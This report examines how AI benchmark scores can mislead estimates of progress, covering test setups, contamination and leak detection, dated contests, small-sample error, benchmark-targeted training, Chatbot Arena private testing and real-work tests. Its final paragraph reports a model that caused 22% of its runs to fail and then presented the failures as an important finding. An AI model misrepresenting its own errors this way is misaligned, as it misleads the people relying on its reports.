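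The two setups also give different pictures of progress between September and November. OpenAI's best score rose by 7.6 points on the standard setup but by only 0.1 on the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve. GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also show saturation. They range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but all lie between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted one. On the adapted setup, the "high" level also scores above the "max" level, so differences this small probably mean very little.

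The standard setup is better for a time series because it has not saturated and is the same for every model. But it may put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning. A rising score could then reflect better note-taking as well as better puzzle-solving. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the interface ARC Prize used for OpenAI's model lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's main results table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

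Training cannot explain any of the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, because the model's parameters are identical in both cases. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it well either, since GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved under both setups. An analyst estimating post-training progress who switched setups partway through a series of scores would credit the whole gap to whichever training method was new at the time.

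Rerunning old models whenever the setup changes avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade of its testing software in February 2026 significantly raised models' scores on that programming benchmark. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and now shows only the new results by default. Rerunning works as long as the companies still offer the old models. Where a score has saturated, a second measure may also help. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes, which can keep falling after the score has reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

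### Leaked problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark for faults. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

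OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Each problem was reviewed by at least six engineers, who found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug report, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that is not in the problem description, as when a report describes one bug but the tests come from a change that repaired three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

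The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the benchmark was already close to saturation at the leading score of 80.9%. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, since OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%.

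Contamination lets models score above such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about this parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the leading score. The effect of contamination could therefore be as large as the progress people were trying to measure, but this doesn't show that contamination caused the rise, because earlier models may have solved many of the same problems.

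To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. All three models had therefore seen some of the material, but the test did not measure how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder leaks, but researchers cannot simply add scores from that benchmark to the old series.

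### Memorised questions in Qwen2.5

Test questions that leak into pretraining data can also distort experiments on post-training. Many academic studies of reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, and some found that its mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the models' pretraining data had included the test questions.

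"Reasoning or Memorization?" cut off each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after 60% of its text and let models continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The Qwen model also completed 20% of the 2024 AIME contest questions exactly, but none of those from 2025.

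Wu and colleagues then built a test that could not have leaked, called RandomCalculation. Their program starts with whole numbers between 0 and 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes of these numbers. It builds longer expressions by repeatedly joining two shorter ones with a randomly chosen operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division). This produced 20 sets of 1,000 problems, one set for each number of calculation steps from 1 to 20. For reinforcement learning, they used the 5-step and 10-step sets, splitting each into 700 training problems and 300 validation problems.

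The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers alone would almost never reach the model. The researchers instead gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct value was b:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 8,586 and the model answers 8,586.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and almost nothing for the relative error, so the reward is about 0.75.

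With this correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, which were 1 or 0 with equal probability, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewards for matching a common wrong answer gave at most small, unsteady gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, which were higher for worse answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance. On MATH-500, by contrast, both random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers had noticeably raised the model's score.

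Random rewards can bring out memorised answers because many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Under random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel out within this range, but a token that drifts outside it gets pushed back. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and the average push is upwards. Memorised answers consist largely of such high-probability tokens. A token with probability 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and usually stays within it, so random rewards have little effect on it.

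The partial prompts are strong evidence of a leak. The reward experiment is weaker evidence that the leak explains all the gains from random rewards, because RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in the kind of problem and in how the reward works. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 was unrelated to mathematics. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the official chat format and 72.2% without it, so training that only taught the model to handle the format could add more than 20 points. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn more generally that benchmark gains may come from peculiarities of the training pipeline rather than from better reasoning.

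### Why later reinforcement learning hides the traces

Wu and colleagues' partial prompts are less revealing after post-training. The base version of Qwen3-14B exactly completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, while the post-trained version completed 7.4%. But both versions answered 74% of the full questions correctly. The post-trained model may respond to a fragment instead of continuing it, so the lower figure doesn't show that it has forgotten the questions.

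Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied this problem by deliberately contaminating models. They leaked a randomly chosen half of the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks. To leak questions during fine-tuning, they trained the model on them together with answers from a stronger reasoning model. To leak questions during reinforcement learning, they had the model attempt them and rewarded its correct answers. The table gives the average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored about 27% before this training.

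| Training after fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.41% | 47.23% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean data | 40.53% | 45.55% |
| Reinforcement learning including leaked questions | 39.72% | 44.96% |

Leaking benchmark questions into the fine-tuning data added 8.82 points, on top of about 11 from clean fine-tuning. Someone unaware of the leak would overstate the benefit of fine-tuning by nearly 80%. Leaked questions in the reinforcement learning stage made no significant difference, although these runs were much shorter than a company's would be.

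Most leak detectors rely on the model being more confident about text it has trained on. One simple detector uses the model's loss on an answer. It depends on the gap

G = (average loss on unleaked questions) − (average loss on leaked questions).

Wang and colleagues rated each detector by how often it ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one, so guessing would score 50%. Before reinforcement learning, the loss detector reached 75.5%. Reinforcement learning on clean data with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem, reduced this to 61.3%. After 156 training steps, it was close to guessing. The best detector, which also needs a reference model, fell from 89.1% to 80.1%.

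Clipping is again responsible. The model's correct answers to unleaked questions vary more, and some are very improbable. Clipping reduces the influence of these unusual answers, so ordinary correct answers have more influence on training. The model then becomes more confident on unleaked questions, where it had more room to do so, and G shrinks. The researchers derive this in a simplified mathematical setting, but an experiment supports it more directly. When they removed clipping from GRPO, the loss detector's result fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. A simpler method that trains on the model's successful answers left detection intact, and adding clipping to a variant of that method hid the leak.

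The model retained the leaked material after clean reinforcement learning, still scoring 5 points above the model that had received the same training without leaks. Four further rounds of fine-tuning on clean data also did not hide the leak, which rules out extra training in general as the explanation.

Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on leaked questions with full worked reasoning. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, and nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. The models also became more confident on questions that had not been leaked, so some of the rise may be real learning about that type of question. A developer could also produce such learning by training for a kind of test without using any leaked questions.

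### How contamination biases a measured rate

If contamination adds c points to a model's true score, then between two dates

measured gain = true gain + change in c.

If contamination adds the same number of points to every model's score, the measured gain between models is still correct, even though every score is too high. But if the true gain is 6 points a year and the contamination effect grows from 2 to 6 points over that year, the measured gain is 10. Such growth is plausible for a public benchmark, because its questions, solutions and discussions spread across the web, and newer models train on newer copies of the web. If a company starts filtering its training data more carefully, the contamination effect shrinks and progress appears to slow.

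The same equation applies to a comparison of one model before and after post-training, but contamination already in the base model can raise or lower the measured gain. If the base model's score already includes memorised answers, post-training can add less. Wang and colleagues' results show this for a leak introduced before reinforcement learning. Clean reinforcement learning raised the uncontaminated Qwen model's score by 2.1 points but lowered the contaminated one's by 1.7. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the uncontaminated model gained 2.1 points and the contaminated one gained 1.0. These differences are small and some of the benchmarks have only 30 questions, but the effect is in the same direction for both models.

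If the base model has memorised answers but does not yet produce them in the test's format, post-training can get credit for knowledge that came from pretraining. For example, if reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 75% on MATH-500, the gain would be 24.4 points over its original score with the chat format, but 2.8 points over its original score without it. Neither figure measures how much of the 75% is recall.

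Such errors grow when researchers convert scores into compute. If the old method gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the 8.82 points that Wang and colleagues produced with leaked questions would look like a 7.6-fold compute-equivalent gain. Nearer the ceiling, each point corresponds to more compute, so the error is larger. Outsiders cannot subtract c reliably, because the detectors they would use to estimate it work worst on the heavily post-trained models they most want to measure. A more reliable approach is to test each model on questions written after its training data ended.

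## Contest problems dated after the model was trained

Programming and mathematics contests produce new problems on known dates. If a contest took place after a model's training data ended, the model cannot have memorised its problems. Researchers can also compare a model's scores on problems from the two sides of its training cutoff:

drop = (score on problems published before the cutoff) − (score on problems published after it).

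A large drop in a model's score on problems dated after its training suggests that it had already seen some of the older problems. This reasoning assumes that the older and newer problems are equally hard, which contest organisers do not guarantee.

### Programming contests

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024. All but nine come from AtCoder and LeetCode, two websites that hold regular programming contests, and the rest come from Codeforces, which has harder problems. A model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass every hidden test. To compare models fairly, the researchers count only problems published after each model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not stated a cutoff.

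Some models did much worse on the newer problems. DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter coding model in September 2023, and its score fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August. Its base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May and almost none from September, so the older problems probably leaked into the pretraining data and affected every model fine-tuned from that base. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches the training cutoff OpenAI gives. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

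Harder contests are unlikely to have caused these drops for DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Their scores stayed fairly level on AtCoder over the same period, so contests in general had not become harder. The LeetCode scores of GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models did not change drastically from month to month, though they should have if LeetCode alone had become harder.

Jain and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions on problems published since September 2023. Post-training raised Llama 3 70B's score by 8.2 points, to 28.3%, and the score of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model by 7.3 points. Some small open models scored much higher on an older public benchmark than on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter post-trained model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, but 26.3% on the easiest third or so of LiveCodeBench.

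LiveCodeBench no longer gives current models unseen problems. Its newest version contains problems from May 2023 to 2025, according to the *LiveCodeBench* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have saturated. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% on 1 September 2026. The ranking has also become hard to interpret. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scores 83.9%, slightly above the 82.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out more than a year later.

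*LiveCodeBench Pro* has more room at the top. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, gathered 584 problems from Codeforces and from the leading international contests for university and school students. They copied each problem while its contest was still running, before solutions or discussions appeared online. They then rated each model as if it were a human contestant, using Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. Under the standard Elo formula, a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d with probability

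1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

The best model in the 2025 results, o4-mini-high, had a rating of 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. It solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which have ratings above 3000. The formula gives it about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so its failure on the hard problems is unsurprising. By 2026, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, which corresponds to a 34% chance on the same problem. It listed Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and GPT-5 at 2176. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, so these ratings don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

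### Mathematics contests

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on mathematics contests soon after the contests are held. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used 162 problems from seven competitions, including the AIME, the Harvard-MIT tournament HMMT, and the US and international olympiads (USAMO and IMO). Models answered each question four times, and the score is the average share of correct answers. A program checked numerical answers, and two human judges graded each proof.

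To look for contamination, the researchers compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to correct for difficulty. If, for example, the top 10% of students scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 contest, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and probably appears less often in training data.

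Progress since then has made these contests nearly useless for comparing leading models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT. It scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, where models have to write full proofs. The best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that year's problems. In May 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues still listed proof competitions among MathArena's main tests, but by the autumn they had retired all the contests.

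MathArena now takes its questions from recent research papers. In ArXivMath, the model must give an exact answer that a new paper has established. In BrokenArXiv, the model is told to prove a claim that a new paper has refuted, and it gets credit for noticing the problem. ArXivLean requires a formal proof that the program Lean can check. ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv get new questions almost every month, and ArXivMath questions leave the active set after three months. In the October 2026 standings, GPT-6.1 Sol led with an average of 80.6% across the three tests, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 62.1%.

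### How much a 30-question contest can show

An AIME year has 30 questions. If a model has an 80% chance on a typical question of this kind, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073,

or about 7 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 66% to 94%. A comparison between two years includes the error of both contests, which raises the standard error to about 10 points. Progress would have to be about 20 points in a year before a researcher could confidently distinguish it from luck. Detecting a 5-point gain would take nearly 500 questions in each year, or sixteen times as many as the AIME has.

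Repeated attempts remove only part of this error. With n questions and m attempts at each,

variance of the score = (B + W/m) / n,

where B is the variance of the model's success rate between questions, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. More attempts shrink the second term but leave B untouched. Suppose a model always solves 18 of the 30 questions and has a 50% chance on each of the other 12. Its expected score is 80%, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10. The standard error is 7.3 points with one attempt per question and 5.3 with four. Even with unlimited attempts, it stays at 4.5, because another contest might have contained more of the questions that this model finds difficult.

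MathArena's published intervals largely leave out this second source of error. Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5 an average of 91.25% on four contests, plus or minus 2.4 points. They treat its four answers to each of 130 questions as 520 independent trials. If its answers to the same question always agreed, there would be only 130 independent trials, and the interval would be plus or minus 4.9 points. The right figure is probably between the two. Balunovic and colleagues also sampled 100 answers per question from four models and found that scores based on four answers varied little. But that test used the same questions every time, so it measured only the variation among answers to the same question.

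Saturation further reduces the number of useful questions. Epoch AI rated competition problems on a common difficulty scale, using the judgements of a mathematics training company and a US olympiad coach. Of the 30 AIME problems, 26 have ratings from 2 to 5, and several models had scored above 95% at each of those levels by 2025. That left four problems to separate the leading models. The 2025 contests that Epoch AI used included only two of the hardest olympiad problems, which are rated 9.

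### Changes in difficulty

ArXivMath shows how much scores can move when only the questions change. The table gives the scores of five models on three monthly editions.

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
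| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

All five models did worse in October than in September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 18.5 points. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so part of the difference may come from which papers happened to appear that month. Whatever the cause, someone who tested one model in September and its successor in October would have underestimated the improvement.

A model's score also depends on who writes the questions. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models each write 65 questions based on papers from the same month, without the usual human review. Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 76% of GPT-6.1 Sol's questions but only 52% of its own. The models ranked in the same order on all three sets, so the choice of writer affected scores much more than comparisons between models.

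Human results help correct for a contest's difficulty when enough people take it, but they work less well when people and models find different things hard. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level on dynamic programming, a standard technique for breaking a problem into smaller ones. Its rating fell to around 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program has to exchange messages with the judge. A contest with more dynamic programming than the previous year's could therefore be easier for the model but just as hard for people. ArXivMath has no human contestants, so its results can't be corrected this way.

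### Uncertain cutoffs and familiar problems

A company's stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while post-training can use newer material until shortly before release. GPT-4-Turbo had a stated cutoff of April 2023 but came out that November. A contest problem from August 2023 would count as unseen, although OpenAI could have used it in post-training. Jain and colleagues found no sudden drop in GPT-4-Turbo's scores that would suggest this happened. But if the post-training data did include contest problems from after the stated cutoff, there would be contaminated problems on both sides of it, and comparing scores before and after might show no drop.

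The release date is a safer dividing line for a model whose parameters no longer change, but it delays the measurement. If a model is released in March, the next AIME is almost a year away. Companies can still update models they run on their own servers. Balunovic and colleagues consider this a minor risk because they test models within days of a contest, and companies usually need longer to add new data to training.

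A new problem can also be a variation on an old one. The same researchers searched the web and found problems similar to eight of the 30 in the 2025 AIME and one of the 30 in the 2025 HMMT. Most of these were easy, and the overlap had little effect on the overall results. The overlap would matter more on a contest where models could solve only the easiest problems.

Companies can also train for a type of contest without seeing the actual problems. Dekoninck and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale. They turned older papers into almost 6,000 questions like those in ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model, on a larger model's answers. The small model gained 2.8 points on newer ArXivMath questions and 10.6 points on a version of BrokenArXiv that asks whether a statement is true or false. It may have learned some mathematics, become more familiar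 with this type of question, or both, and we can't tell which from a question's publication date. A company with much more compute and many more practice problems could produce a larger gain this way.

### Ways to improve the comparison

The best way to handle changes in difficulty between contests is to run old and new models on the same new contest. This also reduces the error from having few questions. Suppose the old model solves 24 of 30 problems, and the new one solves those 24 and three more, a gain of 10 points. The standard error of that gain would be about 9 points if the scores came from separate contests, but it is 5.5 on a shared contest, because only the three problems on which the models differ add noise. That is still too large to establish a 10-point gain, so researchers would need to combine several contests.

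The test setup can still distort such a comparison, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. MathArena originally let models use its programming tools 20 times on each Project Euler problem, a math problem that requires writing code. Raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%.

MathArena saves money by estimating many of the missing scores instead of rerunning every model. Dekoninck and colleagues fit the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the saturation example to individual questions, adding a term for how strongly each question separates good models from weak ones. They estimate that o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would average 17.6% on the tests where GPT-6.1 Sol now averages 80.6%. When they hid known results and predicted them, they were off by 5.5 points on average. That error is small compared with a 63-point gain, but larger than many differences between neighbouring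 models.

Private problem sets allow comparisons over several years without a new contest each time, but outsiders cannot check the questions. Balunovic and colleagues also point out that creators may give some companies access and not others. Good private questions are expensive too. *Humanity's Last Exam* needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract contributors. The extra secrecy may add little when ranking models. Scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4, whose questions human experts write, had a correlation of 0.95 across 28 models. Private questions also saturate, as those in Tier 4 have.

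Grading proofs addresses a different weakness, which is that a model can reach a correct final answer by guessing or spotting a pattern. In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91% on contests that ask only for answers but earned 38% of the points on the IMO, where it had to write proofs. The IMO problems are also harder, so a lack of rigour explains only part of the gap.

Human graders are slow, and models are not always reliable substitutes. On the 2026 USAMO, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9%, while the final human-reviewed score was 47.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with a human-reviewed 74.4%. MathArena got much closer to the human-reviewed scores by using a jury of three models and taking the lowest grade. But the human reviewers could read the jury's explanations, so their grades were not completely independent of the jury's. A six-problem contest is also a very small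 sample.

### From contest scores to a rate of progress

With these precautions, a dated contest can measure a model's skill at a particular kind of mathematics or programming at a particular time, without memorised answers inflating the score. Large changes are convincing even when a contest has few problems. The rise from under 5% to 98% on the USAMO in one year is far too large for sampling error or a somewhat easier paper to explain.

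Identifying what produced such a rise is much harder. Contest scores reflect better base models, more training compute and longer answers, as well as better post-training methods. For example, Zheng and colleagues rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 804 when it answered without extended reasoning and 992 when it used as much reasoning as it could. The model gained these 188 points without new training, while its average answer grew from about 3,600 to 19,000 tokens.

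Contest scores alone can't give a compute-equivalent gain, because the researchers who run these tests usually don't know how much compute went into the models. LiveCodeBench's comparison of base models with their post-trained versions comes closer, because it holds the base model fixed, but it doesn't include the compute used for post-training.

Contests are also too narrow to measure general ability. They favour short, well-defined problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. Even within mathematics, the ranking of models depends on the task. GPT-6.1 Sol beats Claude Opus 5.5 by about 10 points on every recent edition of ArXivMath, but scores 35.8% to Opus's 47.2% on the formal proofs of ArXivLean.

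## Benchmark-targeted training and tests on real work

New problems prevent a model from reciting memorised answers, but the model may still have trained on thousands of similar problems. A score can rise because questions leaked, because the model practised the same kind of task, or because it became better in general. Checking which other tasks the model improved on helps to tell these causes apart. A leak helps only on the leaked questions, practice also helps on new questions of the same kind, and general improvement helps even on kinds of task that the developer never trained for.

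Suppose a model gains 20 points on a public set of bug reports, 15 points on newly written bug reports and 5 points on a different kind of programming work. If the tests are equally sensitive, about 5 of the 20 points come from leaks, 10 from practice and 5 from general improvement. Practice is legitimate and useful to anyone who wants bugs repaired, but a researcher who treats all 15 points as a gain in overall ability and converts them into an equivalent amount of compute overestimates general improvement.

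Developers can screen their training data for leaked benchmark items, but this doesn't stop a model from practising the kind of work a benchmark tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The benchmarks included three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The training tasks are also command-line work, so a model that trains on them is practising for Terminal-Bench even if none of the tasks overlap.

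### Why reinforcement learning encourages practice

Most benchmarks, like reinforcement learning environments, consist of a task, a place to work on it and a program that scores the result. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, quotes an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. A hidden program checks that the results match the original library's and that the new code is on average at least 5,000 times as fast. A developer could make a new training environment by choosing another library and keeping the two checks.

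Work that takes human judgement to assess, such as deciding which experiment to run next, offers no such ready-made reward. Developers can therefore train models most easily on the kinds of task that benchmarks also contain, whether or not they are aiming at a benchmark. This fits Epoch AI's finding that AI progress has recently accelerated mainly in mathematics and programming.

### Giving every model the same practice

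Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named the problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They studied base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models with similar pretraining compute, those released after November 2023 scored clearly higher than older ones. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each benchmark, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

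Suppose an old model scores 40% on a benchmark and a new one scores 55%, and the same benchmark-targeted training then raises them to 58% and 60%. The new model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 2, so most of it came from earlier training of this kind. A researcher who skipped this step would have attributed all 15 points to more efficient pretraining.

This is strong evidence about two benchmarks and the base models of that period, but it does not show that progress in general was not real. Extra practice can also bring both models close to a benchmark's maximum score, where any real difference between them would look smaller. The method is harder to apply to the leading models of 2026, because outsiders cannot freely retrain closed models and a short round of fine-tuning on an older model would not match a long reinforcement learning run.

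### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting can raise scores without further training. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the difference between two models' ratings to the chance that one beats the other, as the Elo system does.

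*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions for the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first quarter of 2025. Each rating depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average.

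To measure the effect, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 21 points above their true rating. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper's simulation results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

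Private testing also gives a company more prompts and votes to train on. The researchers fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget while raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose results closely track Arena ratings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Someone looking only at ArenaHard would record a large algorithmic gain, because the score doubled at constant compute.

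Many of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. But whatever their motives, it follows from simple statistics that picking the best of several noisy ratings inflates the score. This inflation distorts a measured rate of progress only if it changes over time. If a company tested one version last year and 27 this year, luck alone would add about 21 points to its apparent progress.

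### FrontierCode

Passing a benchmark's automatic checks does not guarantee usable work. METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers to judge AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-benchVerified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents could not respond to feedback, as a human contributor would, so this result is not a limit on what they could achieve. It is also little evidence of the rate of progress, because if maintainers reject half of all passing solutions every year, the number of usable solutions grows at the same percentage rate as the number of passing ones.

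FrontierCode grades solutions by the maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria for whether a change is good enough to accept. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score. Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more essential criteria. It also puts more weight on requirements not stated in the instructions, such as fixing every copy of a bug when only one is reported.

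Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by applying further reinforcement learning to Kimi K3. The table compares both models with GPT-6 Astra on older and newer tests.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
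| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 42.8% |

SWE-2 beats GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but scores less than half as high as Astra on version 4. Both models score around 90% on version 2.1, so saturation could hide a large difference there. Saturation can't explain the gap of only 3 points on FrontierCode 1.1, where both score near 50%. That gap grows to 19 points on FrontierCode 2.0. These scores can't show whether SWE-2's training suited the older tests particularly well or GPT-6 Astra is better at large tasks with unstated requirements, which FrontierCode 2.0 tests more heavily.

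Comparing SWE-2 with Kimi K3 is more informative, because Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning. That training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, which came out almost seven weeks after SWE-2. The gains therefore carried over to harder programming tasks. The transfer is still narrow, since Cognition made both the model and the tests, and the two may reflect the same ideas about good code.

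The leading score on version 2.0 of FrontierCode is now 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Cognition's October results, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Earlier progress is hard to trace because the test keeps changing. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the first version, as The Decoder reports, and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on version 1.1. Outside checks are also limited. Epoch AI gave version 1.1 the verdict "Not enough info" in its review, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

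### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

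*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. The score is the share of grading criteria that a model met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. A score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to that point, because the criteria it met may be the easier ones. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

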